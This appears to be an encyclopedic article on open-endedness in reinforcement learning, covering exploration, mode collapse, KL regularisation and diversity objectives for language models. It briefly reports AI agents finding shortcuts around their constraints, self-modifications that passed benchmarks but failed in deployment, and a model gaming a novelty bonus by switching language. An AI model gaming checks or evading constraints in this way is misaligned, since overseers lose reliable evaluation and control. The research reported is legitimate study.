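# Open-endedness in reinforcement learning: exploration, diverse behaviour and learning without a fixed objective

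## Background: exploration, exploitation and the aim of open-endedness

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn it reward. Engineers have used it to train game players, robot controllers and, more recently, language models. Open-endedness is the aim of building systems that keep producing new and worthwhile things, with no final target at which to stop. It developed mostly in the study of artificial life. Both involve exploration, which means trying options whose value is not yet known. A reinforcement learner normally explores to find the best behaviour and has little reason to continue once it has found it, whereas an open-ended system explores because new behaviours are what it is meant to produce.

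The basic vocabulary is small. The learning program is the *agent*, and whatever it acts on is the *environment*. At each time step $t$ the agent receives an observation $o_t$, takes an action $a_t$ and gets back a number, the *reward*. Its *policy*, written $\pi(a_t \mid o_t)$, is the rule that gives the probability of each action after each observation. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network with adjustable parameters $\theta$. Training changes those parameters so as to raise the *expected return*, which Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, write as

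$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the policy's runs, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor, at most 1, that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 that arrives at step 3 contributes $10 \times 0.9^3 = 7.29$, so a policy that waits for it has a higher return than one that takes a reward of 5 immediately. If the reward of 10 arrives at step 10 instead, it contributes about 3.5, and taking the 5 gives the higher return. The formula has no term for how a policy obtains its return or how many other ways of obtaining it exist.

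### A machine with two levers

The multi-armed bandit, a slot machine with several levers, is the simplest environment in which exploration matters. Suppose it has two levers, and that the left pays one coin with probability 0.4 and the right pays one coin with probability 0.6. The agent knows neither probability and has 1,000 pulls. It would earn 600 coins on average by always pulling the right lever and 400 by always pulling the left.

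An agent that follows the greedy rule, pure *exploitation*, pulls each lever once and then always pulls the one with the higher average so far. With probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, the right lever pays nothing on its first pull and the left lever pays a coin. The left average is then 1 and the right average 0. The left average will fall towards 0.4 but can never reach 0, because the first coin still counts. The right average stays at 0 because the agent never pulls that lever again. The agent spends the remaining 998 pulls on the worse lever and forgoes about 200 coins.

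The greedy agent can also lock onto the worse lever when both first pulls pay nothing, which happens with probability 0.24. If it breaks ties at random, it will then stay permanently with whichever lever pays first, and this is the left one with probability 0.4. That adds 0.096 to the probability of locking onto the worse lever, so the greedy rule does so in at least a quarter of all runs.

*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) works through a similar case, also with a failure probability of one quarter, and attributes the failure to partial feedback, meaning that the agent sees only the payment from the lever it pulled. If the machine displayed both results every time, the greedy rule would correct itself. A longer trial period at the start does not rule out this failure. An exercise in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) asks the reader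 to prove that after a fixed number of trials of each lever, the greedy rule still abandons the better one for ever with a probability at least proportional to the gap between the two average payments. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) describes a positive probability of such failure as typical for bandits.

The remedy is *exploration*, which means sometimes pulling a lever that does not look best. Under a common rule, epsilon-greedy, the agent pulls a random lever with some small probability ε and the apparently best one otherwise. With ε = 0.1, a neglected right lever still gets about 50 pulls in a thousand, usually enough for its average to rise above the left one's. Once the agent has settled on the right lever, it still pulls the left one about 50 times in a thousand, losing an average of 0.2 coins each time, or 10 coins in all. That is far less than the 200 coins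 it would lose by staying on the left lever, but exploring gains nothing when the estimates are good, so practitioners commonly shrink ε as training goes on. Continued exploration is useful mainly when a machine's payments change over time.

Not every bandit problem needs deliberate exploration. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) shows that when there are many arms and a good share of them are nearly as good as the best, the greedy rule quickly settles on one of these while a more careful algorithm is still working through its initial trials. How much to explore therefore depends on the problem, and all of this work judges the choice by how much reward it earns.

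### When new behaviour is the aim

According to Jiang and colleagues, reinforcement learning accepts worse performance in the short term because exploring is the only way to perform better later. Without that later gain, there would be no reason to explore. In *Open-endedness*, Stanley, Lehman and Soros (2017) contrast this with the history of life on Earth, which they regard as a single run of a single algorithm. That run has lasted several billion years and still produces new things, whereas a machine-learning program ends when it either solves its problem or fails.

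Open-endedness is, informally, the ability of a system to keep inventing new, interesting and increasingly complex artefacts without a fixed objective or a predefined end. This definition is close to the wording of *Hyperagents* (2026), a paper on agents that modify themselves. An artefact is anything the system outputs over time, such as a policy, a task, a program or a picture. The artefacts must be interesting as well as new, since static on a television screen is new at every moment and nobody would call it inventive. Formal definitions therefore include an observer, who must be able to learn something from the system's output.

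Engineers can train an agent to maximise a reward for novelty, and many have. This objective differs from a fixed one because what counts as novel depends on what the system has already done. A behaviour that earns a high reward today earns little once it has become familiar, so the agent has no single best behaviour to settle on, unlike with the two levers.

Open-ended learning also requires an environment that keeps providing new things to discover. A two-lever machine has nothing left to discover after a few hundred pulls, whatever motivates the agent. Stanley and colleagues give the example of trees, which began as a new solution to the problem of survival and then created an opportunity for giraffes, which feed on high leaves. They think the most powerful open-ended system would generate new problems as well as new solutions.

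### Deception and stepping stones

Another argument for exploring without a target is that it can help to reach one. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, introduce this argument with the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens around a finger pushed into each end. The goal is to free the fingers, so the obvious measure of progress is how far apart they are. Pulling them apart increases the distance slightly but leaves them trapped. The solution is to push them together first, which seems to trap them more firmly. The measure of progress is *deceptive* because following it leads away from the solution. Pushing inwards is a *stepping stone*, a move or partial solution that has no value by the final measure but makes a valuable one reachable.

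The greedy agent at the slot machine failed because its estimate was wrong, and more pulls would have corrected it. In the finger trap, the agent fails even though its measurement is exact, because following that measurement leads away from the solution. Collecting more of the same data therefore does not help, and random actions help only if they happen to take the agent through the whole detour.

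Researchers in evolutionary computation, who breed populations of candidate solutions by mutation and selection, had many methods for dealing with deception before 2011. Some kept the population diverse, some occasionally accepted a worse candidate, and others trained on a series of graded tasks. Lehman and Stanley argue that most of these methods still rely on the same misleading score, and that a graded series requires the designer to know the stepping stones beforehand, which the designer doesn't when the goal is ambitious. Their method, novelty search, ignores the goal and selects for behaviour unlike any seen before.

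It is harder to say how common deception is. Lehman and Stanley call a problem deceptive if a reasonable algorithm will not reach the objective in a reasonable time, so it is difficult to tell in advance which problems are deceptive. They also acknowledge that other researchers thought the importance of deception was exaggerated. The general claim that ambitious goals tend to be deceptive therefore relies a good deal on examples. One example, from Stanley and Lehman's *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, is the microwave oven, whose key component was originally developed to drive radar.

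A better documented case is Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing among variants and could branch from one another's results. In their chapter *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* (2011), Lehman and Stanley report that the immediate ancestors of pictures resembling cars or faces mostly did not look like cars or faces. Users who set out to breed a particular sort of image were often frustrated. When Stanley and Woolley made finished Picbreeder images the explicit target of an automatic search with the same algorithm and encoding, the search could not effectively evolve them again. This is good evidence that resemblance to the target was a poor guide for this algorithm, but weaker evidence about objectives in general. The Picbreeder images were also selected throughout by people with their own tastes.

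The chapter also makes an argument more directly about open-endedness, which is that a search with a single fixed goal eventually stops innovating. If the goal is deceptive, progress stops before the search reaches it, and if not, innovation stops once the search reaches it. The second case applies even if deception is rare.

### How the agenda developed

Artificial-life researchers took up the problem first. They built simulated worlds, including Thomas Ray's Tierra, Avida and Alastair Channon's Geb, in which digital creatures compete and reproduce with no goal beyond survival and replication. According to *TerraLingua* (2026), they hoped to create systems that continuously generate novel behaviours without cycling through a predefined set. In 1992 Mark Bedau introduced statistics for judging whether a system achieved this, and Geb later passed the most demanding of his tests. Stanley and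 colleagues recall that this satisfied few people, because observers could see the creatures learning to chase each other but not much else.

Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley first described in 2008, took open-endedness out of simulated ecosystems and made it an algorithm that could run on a maze or a walking robot. Like earlier systems, it stopped finding new behaviours, within days by its inventors' own account, because a maze has a limited number of places to reach. Workshops on open-ended evolution at the artificial-life conferences in 2015 and 2016 kept a small community working on what these systems lacked.

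Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, gave the work a new purpose. He describes an AI-generating algorithm, which would itself learn how to produce general AI, so that researchers would not have to invent dozens of components and combine them by hand. The approach has three "pillars": learning the network architecture, learning the learning algorithm, and generating the environments in which to learn. He considers the third the hardest and the least studied. He supports the approach by pointing out that learned components have replaced hand-designed ones in computer vision and elsewhere. He also argues that Darwinian evolution produced human intelligence, which proves that such an algorithm can exist. Clune acknowledges that this does not prove one is feasible to run, because evolution used "unfathomable amounts of computation" and how to abstract what made it work is an open scientific question.

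Jiang and colleagues then redefine exploration as choosing what to learn from. Even an agent that explores a fixed simulator perfectly can learn only what the simulator contains, and a language model trained on a fixed body of text has the same limit. Their example is a virtual assistant that, however well trained, falls out of date as products and events change. They propose an inner loop that trains on the current data or simulator, and an outer loop that keeps searching for new data or simulator settings from which the learner can gain the most. They claim that increasingly general intelligence arises if and only if exploration is open-ended. This claim depends on the assumptions that the agent keeps its old solutions and never stops finding new challenges, both of which are hard to arrange.

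By then the subject had reached the main machine-learning conferences, with workshops on Agent Learning in Open-Endedness at ICLR in 2022 and NeurIPS in 2023. In the position paper *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) argued that an AI that surpasses people in all areas would have to discover things that are in nobody's data, and that larger fixed datasets would not automatically provide this ability. They thought the ingredients were now in place, because models trained on vast amounts of human writing have learned something about what people find interesting, and the lack of this knowledge had long held the field back.

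### Who pursues it in 2026

Much of the effort has moved into companies that want AI to improve itself. Sakana AI, a Tokyo company, has set up a Recursive Self-Improvement Lab and presents its earlier open-ended projects as the groundwork. One of these, the Darwin Gödel Machine, made with the University of British Columbia, is a lineage of coding agents that rewrite their own code. In another, Digital Red Queen, made with MIT, language models write programs that compete inside a simulated computer. The company also reports failures, including self-modifications that passed benchmarks but failed in deployment, and agents that found shortcuts around their constraints.

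Recursive, which has offices in San Francisco and London, says the fastest path to superintelligence is AI that improves itself "via open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation". Several people behind the academic agenda are at the company. Pratty reports in Sifted that its founders include Richard Socher and Tim Rocktäschel, an author of both the 2022 and 2024 papers. Clune writes in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* that he is also a co-founder.

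Recursive's results so far are narrower than its programme. Its *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) describes a system that automates research "for a target objective" and has set records on three benchmarks, for language-model training and for the low-level code that runs on graphics chips. These results are impressive optimisation, but the system had a set score to beat on each benchmark. Constantin's *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI* (2026) reports that in October the company released a coding model that its own AI had helped to build. University research also continues, and some of it returns to older experiments. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) reruns Picbreeder with AI models in place of the human visitors, and still describes building a credibly open-ended artificial system as an open problem.

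### The working parts

The design of an open-ended system has to start with the training objective. Rewarding return alone tends to drive a policy towards a single behaviour, while other objectives leave several behaviours equally good. A bonus can reward the agent for reaching unfamiliar situations. A single network can hold many distinct skills and switch between them according to an input label. An archive keeps past solutions, including some that score badly, so that the search can continue from them later. When the agent runs out of problems, a task generator supplies more, and a language model can both propose variations and judge which are interesting. Since there is no target score, the builder also needs a testable definition of open-endedness and a measure of progress, as well as a way to control a system whose results nobody can foresee.

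## Why maximising reward ends in one behaviour

Expected return is an average over everything a policy might do, so it can't exceed the return of the best option. Sometimes choosing a worse action lowers the average, and switching between equally good actions doesn't raise it. If both levers of the slot machine paid with probability 0.6, an agent would earn the same on average by always pulling the left one, always pulling the right one, or alternating.

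A classical theorem extends this to problems with many steps. Write $Q^*(s,a)$ for the highest expected return an agent can obtain after taking action $a$ in state $s$, where the state is everything about the environment that affects what happens next. The highest return from state $s$ is then

$$V^*(s) = \max_a Q^*(s,a).$$

An agent obtains this return by choosing one action with the largest $Q^*$ in each state and taking it every time, so at least one optimal policy is deterministic. The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, a discount factor below 1, fixed rules and an agent that can see the state. Outside these conditions, random behaviour can be strictly better, as for a rock-paper-scissors player whose opponent adapts.

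When several actions tie, random policies can be optimal too, but they never earn more. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, applies this to a language model that earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If a question has many right answers, a model that always gives the same one gets a perfect score, and so does a model that gives all of them in any proportions. Since their scores are equal, which of these models training produces depends on the path it takes.

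### Why the commoner answer gains faster

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse that path in a simplified case where the policy picks one of several finished outcomes. Each outcome $i$ has a reward $r_i$ and an adjustable score $z_i$, called a logit. The softmax rule turns the logits into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_k e^{z_k}$. The average reward is $\bar r = \sum_k p_k r_k$, and an outcome's *advantage* is its reward minus that average, $a_i = r_i - \bar r$.

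Training moves each logit in the direction that raises the average reward. Differentiating $\bar r$ gives

$$\frac{\partial \bar r}{\partial z_i} = p_i (r_i - \bar r) = p_i a_i.$$

If training follows this gradient in very small steps, an idealisation called gradient flow, then $z_i$ changes at the rate $p_i a_i$. The softmax rule makes $\log(p_i/p_j)$ equal to $z_i - z_j$, so

$$\frac{d}{dt} \log \frac{p_i}{p_j} = p_i a_i - p_j a_j.$$

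The probability appears in the rate because an outcome affects the update only when the policy produces it. If two outcomes are equally good, they have the same advantage, but the more common one is reinforced more because the policy produces it more often.

Suppose a question has two right answers, each with reward 1, and one wrong answer with reward 0. The policy initially gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so each right answer has an advantage of 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. The log of the ratio between the two right answers' probabilities initially grows at 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.04 per unit of training time. Solving the equations from this starting point gives the following results.

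| Training time | Commoner right answer | Rarer right answer | Wrong answer | Ratio of right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.7 |
| 63 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.01 | 3.8 |
| 640 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.0009 | 10 |
| 70,000 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.000007 | 100 |

By the time the policy is right 99% of the time, the rarer right answer has lost almost a third of its probability, although it is as good as the other. The drift then slows sharply. Each right answer's advantage equals the probability the policy still gives to wrong answers, which shrinks roughly as $1/(2t)$ late in training. The log-ratio of the common answer's probability to the rarer one's therefore grows like half the logarithm of time. The ratio grows like $\sqrt{t}$, so training time must increase about a hundredfold for the ratio to increase tenfold.

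Sinha and colleagues describe the growth as exponential because the leading outcome's update grows with its probability, but they overlook the advantage, which goes to zero as the errors disappear. Even when two outcomes have unequal rewards, such as 1 and 0.9, the ratio of their probabilities eventually grows linearly with time rather than exponentially. They are right that the policy converges to a single answer, but when the answers are equally good, this smooth drift is too slow to explain a rapid collapse.

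They also attribute the collapse to expected return itself, whatever the optimisation algorithm, but the factor $p_i$ comes from combining a softmax policy with the ordinary gradient. Under the natural gradient, a common alternative that corrects for how the logits map to probabilities, each logit moves at the rate $a_i$, without the factor $p_i$. The log-ratio then changes at the rate $r_i - r_j$, so equally good answers keep their initial ratio.

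Real training is also noisier than gradient flow, because it estimates the gradient from a limited number of samples. Suppose a policy splits its choices evenly between two right answers and never errs. In the simplest policy-gradient method, each rewarded sample raises the logit of the answer sampled, so whichever answer comes up first becomes slightly more likely to come up again. These changes cancel out on average over many training runs, but not within a single run.

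Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, proved a version of this. In their setting, once the policy has stopped making errors, its expected distance from an even spread over the valid choices never decreases. They also trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to find paths between pairs of points in a random graph of 100 nodes. To measure variety, they drew 100 samples for each pair and counted the distinct correct paths. Accuracy on the training pairs reached 100%, but the count kept falling until the model produced only one path per pair. Accuracy on new pairs declined as the variety disappeared.

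### Entropy bonuses and KL penalties

The usual remedy is to add a term to the objective that rewards spread or penalises change, a technique called *regularisation*. One such term is the policy's entropy,

$$H(\pi) = -\sum_y \pi(y) \log \pi(y),$$

which is zero when the policy always gives the same answer $y$ and largest when all answers are equally likely. In the worked example it falls from 1.03 at the start to 0.57 when the policy is 99% right. An even split between the two right answers would have an entropy of 0.69.

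For language models, developers more often penalise the distance from a *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. They measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y))$ over the policy's own answers and is zero when the two policies agree. The objective becomes

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R(y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}),$$

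where $R(y)$ is the reward and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the reference policy gives every answer the same probability, the penalty differs from an entropy bonus only by a constant, so one formula covers both.

The optimum follows from a balancing argument. A little extra probability on answer $y$ earns $R(y)$ and costs $\beta(\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)) + 1)$. At the optimum the earnings minus the cost must be the same for every answer, since otherwise shifting probability from one answer to another would help. Solving for $\pi$ gives

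$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, \exp\!\big(R(y)/\beta\big).$$

The exponential makes the optimum very sensitive to small differences in reward. Suppose two answers are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1. At $\beta = 0.1$, the better answer is $e^1$, or about 2.7, times as likely as the other. At $\beta = 0.01$, it is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely. At $\beta = 0.001$, which *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes as a commonly used value, the odds exceed $10^{43}$ to 1.

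With equal rewards the exponential factors cancel, so the two answers keep the probability ratio they had under the reference policy, whatever the value of $\beta$. In the worked example with $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum gives the two right answers probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375, still 5 to 3, and the wrong one about 0.00001. If one right answer had been a thousand times as likely as the other under the reference policy, it would remain so under the optimum.

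When two answers differ in both reward and reference probability, $\beta$ determines which becomes more likely. GX-Chen and colleagues construct a case in which one group of answers has a reward of 0.75 and another has a reward of 1.0 but is less likely under the reference policy. The formula predicts that the higher-reward group becomes more likely when $\beta$ falls below about 0.13. In their simulation, the lower-reward answers were more likely at $\beta = 0.15$ and the higher-reward answers at $\beta = 0.10$.

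### Whether regularisation prevents collapse

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the regularised optimum cannot be deterministic, because it gives every answer a probability above zero, provided the reference policy does. The proof is correct, but it allows an answer to have a probability of one in $10^{43}$, which is too low for any user ever to see it. GX-Chen and colleagues use a stricter standard, under which a policy is diverse only if all high-reward answers have high probability. The optimum itself often fails that standard, so even a perfect optimiser with unlimited computing power would often produce a policy with little variety.

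Sinha and colleagues argue instead that regularisers only delay the collapse. Their equation does not show this, because it describes the objective without a regulariser. With a fixed $\beta$ and exact gradients, the drift in the worked example stops at the optimum of 0.625 and 0.375, which is stable. If regularised policies collapse further than their optimum, the cause must be something other than the objective.

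GX-Chen and colleagues trained a language model with three billion parameters to output a random integer, either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the correct format. Across a range of $\beta$ values, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty converged on a single answer. Most settled on 1, which the model had favoured before training. The formula predicts that the original ratio will survive, which explains a preference for 1 but not the near-total loss of 2. It also cannot explain the runs that settled on 2, since the optimum never makes the rarer of two equally rewarded answers the more common one. Even so, the later version of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, presented at ICLR in 2026, attributes the collapse to the objective, regardless of which algorithm optimises it.

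*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (Li, Galhotra and Cardie, 2026) attributes the loss of diversity to finite sampling. The paper studies Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method that samples a group of answers to one question and scores each answer relative to the group's average. In a simulation, a policy chose among 300 possible responses. Two sets of 20 responses were correct, and each set started with about 48% of the probability. The two sets would have stayed equally likely with infinitely many samples, but their probabilities diverged with groups of 8, 16 or 32, generally faster in smaller groups.

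They then ran 900 trials with a KL penalty, some of them with sets of unequal size. In 832 trials, one set became so rare within 1,000 steps that a group would contain less than one example of it on average. Only 2.6% of those sets rose back above that level in the next 200 updates. A policy that no longer samples an answer receives no reward for it, so only the KL penalty can restore it. A longer observation period might have shown more recoveries, but the typical set was heading towards zero.

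Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning*, where they prove that two biases exist. The first, "selection bias", makes a right answer more likely to gain probability if the model already gave it often before reinforcement learning. For example, an answer with a probability of 1% is missing from a group of 16 samples about 85% of the time. The second, "reinforcement bias", means that each right answer gains probability in proportion to its original probability. This widens the absolute gap between right answers but leaves their ratio unchanged, so selection bias better explains why some of them disappear.

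Another explanation, from Dymetman, is that a policy may be unable to represent the regularised optimum. As $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, that optimum approaches what he calls the filtered model, the base model with its wrong answers removed and the rest in their original proportions. In his example, a sequence of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2, is right if its first and last symbols match, which is true of nine of the 27 possible sequences. The trained policy chooses each symbol based only on the previous one, so its choice of the last symbol cannot depend directly on the first. At $\beta = 0.2$, 97% of its probability went to 000, 111 and 222, and at $\beta = 0.1$, 97% went to 000 alone.

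Dymetman attributes this to the policy's limits, because it can easily memorise one right answer but cannot reproduce all nine in proportion. These limits explain why the policy loses six right answers, but not why it loses two more. A policy that copies each symbol from the one before is always right and can still spread its choices over 000, 111 and 222. It also incurs a smaller KL penalty than a policy that always outputs 000. The last stage of the collapse therefore comes from the path gradient ascent takes. Dymetman reports the same effect in a policy that could represent the filtered model but still collapsed when training began with a very small $\beta$. Starting from the solution for a moderate $\beta$ substantially reduced the collapse.

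The dispute involves two separate causes of narrowing. When rewards differ and $\beta$ is small, the objective itself favours a narrow policy, and better optimisation makes the policy narrower. When rewards are equal, the objective preserves whatever balance the base model had, and the further narrowing comes from sampling and the path of training. Larger groups of samples or replaying old answers can address the second cause but not the first. The first requires a different reward or objective, such as Sinha and colleagues' inverse probability scaling, which divides each outcome's reward by its probability.

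Stronger regularisation can also reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues found that a KL penalty preserved many paths per pair in their graph but limited training accuracy, and that a larger coefficient strengthened both effects. Gai and colleagues found that an entropy bonus improved results on Countdown, a puzzle with many valid ways to combine given numbers to reach a target, but worsened them on the mathematics test MATH500. An entropy penalty had the opposite effects. Their explanation is that spreading probability over more answers helps when a problem has many right answers, but when it has few, most of the spread probability goes to wrong ones.

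### Evidence from language models

Korbak, Perez and Buckley warned in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) that plain reward maximisation turns a language model into a "degenerate distribution", which produces very few different texts. Measurements on trained models broadly support this, though the size of the effect depends on the task and on how variety is measured.

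The number task of GX-Chen and colleagues is an extreme case, in which the entropy of the valid answers fell to almost zero in most ordinary runs. They also trained a smaller model on open-ended user requests with GRPO and a learned reward. A score for variety of meaning fell from 0.220 to 0.193, even though the variety of word sequences increased. The number of functionally distinct answers hardly changed, from 4.01 to 3.96.

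In the largest survey of finished models, *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 100 open-ended requests from real users, such as writing a metaphor about time, and drew 50 responses to each from every model, using settings that allow a good deal of randomness. They converted each response to a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the responses in pairs. For the 25 models reported in detail, the average similarity among a model's responses to the same request exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Responses paired at random from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but that comparison exaggerates the effect because two answers to the same request share a topic.

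Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. The 1,250 metaphors about time fell into two visible clusters, a large one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver. Two models from the same company wrote the same motto for a social media page. A sampling method meant to encourage variety reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

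These results show that the models' answers are similar, but not that reward maximisation is the cause. The survey compared finished models with one another, not with their own earlier versions. The researchers suggest that models from different companies may give similar answers because of shared training data or text generated by other models. Experiments that test the same model before and after training provide stronger evidence about reinforcement learning.

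### What pass@k measures

Many of those experiments use *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If a model makes $n$ attempts and $c$ of them are right, the standard estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}.$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ attempts drawn from the $n$ are all wrong. With 4 right answers in 64 attempts, pass@1 is 0.06 and pass@8 is 0.42.

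Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@k. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time. After training, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 0.30 to 0.45, but its average pass@16 falls from above 0.99 to 0.50 because it now fails the second problem on every attempt.

Pass@k measures variety only indirectly. For a single problem, it depends on how often the model is right, not on how many different right answers it gives, so a model that has memorised one solution per problem can score perfectly. Pass@k detects when a model keeps using one wrong approach on problems it does not usually solve, but it can miss the loss of equally good solutions described in the worked example.

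Li and colleagues trained two small models with GRPO on 7,500 mathematics problems and tested them on six benchmarks. The 0.5-billion-parameter model's average pass@1 rose from 20.9% to 24.8%, and its average pass@8 rose from 44.2% to 45.4%. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's average pass@1 rose from 36.7% to 37.9%, and its average pass@8 rose from 59.9% to 60.2%. Both models gained less at eight attempts than at one, and their pass@8 fell on GSM8K, which contains school-level word problems. Training had mostly made the models more reliable on problems they could already solve within a few attempts.

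### New abilities or sharper old ones

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues (2025) extended this argument to larger $k$. In mathematical reasoning, the trained model's advantage over its base model shrank as the number of attempts grew, and at large $k$ the base model could match or outperform it. They concluded that reinforcement learning shifts probability towards solutions the base model can already produce and does not add new ones, which would mean that exploration during training found no new solutions.

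Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, asked whether this also holds when a model can use tools. Resampling may not be enough then. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent must first search for the director's name and then use it in a second search. Repeated attempts that each make only one search cannot do this.

The experiment started from a seven-billion-parameter model with a search tool. One copy learned by reinforcement from 200 questions, with a reward only for an exactly correct answer. Another learned by imitating worked solutions to the same questions. Each model then had 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems in three categories, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt. The mathematics problems allowed no searching and were not part of the training. The table shows how many problems each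 model solved at least once.

| Test problems | Base model | After reinforcement | Gained by reinforcement | Lost by reinforcement | After imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no tool | 84 | 84 | 3 | 3 | 89 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 5 | 1 | 85 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 5 | 1 | 73 |

On the dependent searches, the base model and the reinforced model performed almost equally well with one or a few attempts, and the gap between them was widest at 64 attempts. This is the opposite of the pattern in mathematical reasoning, and sharpening alone does not readily explain it. Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning adds abilities on tasks that require several connected steps.

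The counts are small, however. If training had made no difference, chance would still produce a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 about one time in five. The mathematics results show no net change, with three problems gained and three lost. A model can also fail all 64 attempts at a problem it is able to solve. If it succeeds 1% of the time, it has a 53% chance of failing every attempt. The evidence from the comparison with imitation is stronger. On the dependent searches, the reinforced model solved nine problems that the imitating model did not, and the reverse happened only once. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in fifty.

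Their account of the mechanism is also compatible with the sceptical reading. They found that reinforcement learning shifted the agent towards strategies the base model already had, and that most of the improvement came from how the agent used the information it retrieved rather than from what it searched for. Combining existing steps more reliably can make a long task solvable in practice. If a task needs five steps and each succeeds half the time, all five succeed about 3% of the time, but at 90% per step they all succeed 59% of the time. Whether this counts as a new ability or an improvement in an old one is partly a matter of definition.

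Zhai and colleagues define a model's capability boundary as the set of problems it can solve at least once with unlimited attempts. This definition does not settle the question, because a softmax policy gives every possible answer some probability above zero. With unlimited attempts and enough room to write the answer, any such model would eventually solve every problem. The boundary differs between models only when the number of attempts is limited, and its position then depends on that limit. The experiments by Zhai and by Li also used short training runs and models of at most seven billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about how far much longer training could move the boundary.

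## Training objectives under which several behaviours are optimal

A policy that always produces the same right answer has the same expected return as one that produces ten different right answers. Researchers have therefore tried changing the objective so that the second policy scores higher. For each change, they must specify what makes two behaviours different, which goals might matter, or how much worse one behaviour may be than another. Most changes also reduce reward somewhat.

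### Bonuses for answers that differ

The most direct change gives extra reward to answers that are unlike the policy's other answers. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, do this with a method called DARLING, which builds on GRPO. The model writes a group of $n$ answers to each prompt, and a trained classifier decides for each pair whether the two answers mean the same thing. If $d(y_i, y_j)$ is 1 for a different pair and 0 for an equivalent one, the new reward is

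$$\tilde r_i = r(y_i) \times \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j \neq i} d(y_i, y_j).$$

Suppose a model writes four jokes about programming, each with a quality of 0.9, and two of them use the same pun on "bug". Each of those two differs from only two of the other three jokes, so its reward falls by a third, to 0.6, while the other two jokes still get 0.9. The group average is 0.75, so training makes the repeated joke less likely and the other two more likely. Under the original reward, all four jokes would have scored 0.9, the same as the group average, and the model would have learned nothing from them.

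In one experiment, an eight-billion-parameter model was trained on 10,000 user requests. On a novelty test, it gave 5.3 distinct answers before training, 2.1 after GRPO and 5.5 after DARLING. A language model acting as judge also preferred DARLING's answers, with a win rate of 55% against 49% for GRPO. But DARLING also omits GRPO's usual step of dividing the advantages in each group by their standard deviation, and this change accounts for more than half of the gain in quality. GRPO without this step had a win rate of 53% but still gave only 2.3 distinct answers, so the variety comes from the bonus.

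DARLING also improved results on four mathematics competitions. A four-billion-parameter model's average pass@1 was 26.9%, compared with 23.4% for GRPO, and its pass@128 was 61.0%, compared with 53.4%. When Li and colleagues measured difference by counting four-word sequences that appeared in no other answer, instead of using the classifier, the model often earned the bonus by switching language or remarking on how hard the problem was. Its pass@1 fell to 22.5%, below that of GRPO.

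Hamid, Orney and colleagues (2025), in *Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning*, score a whole group of attempts at once. They multiply the group's average return by a measure of its variety,

$$f(\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n) = \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n R(\tau_i)\Big)\, d(\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n),$$

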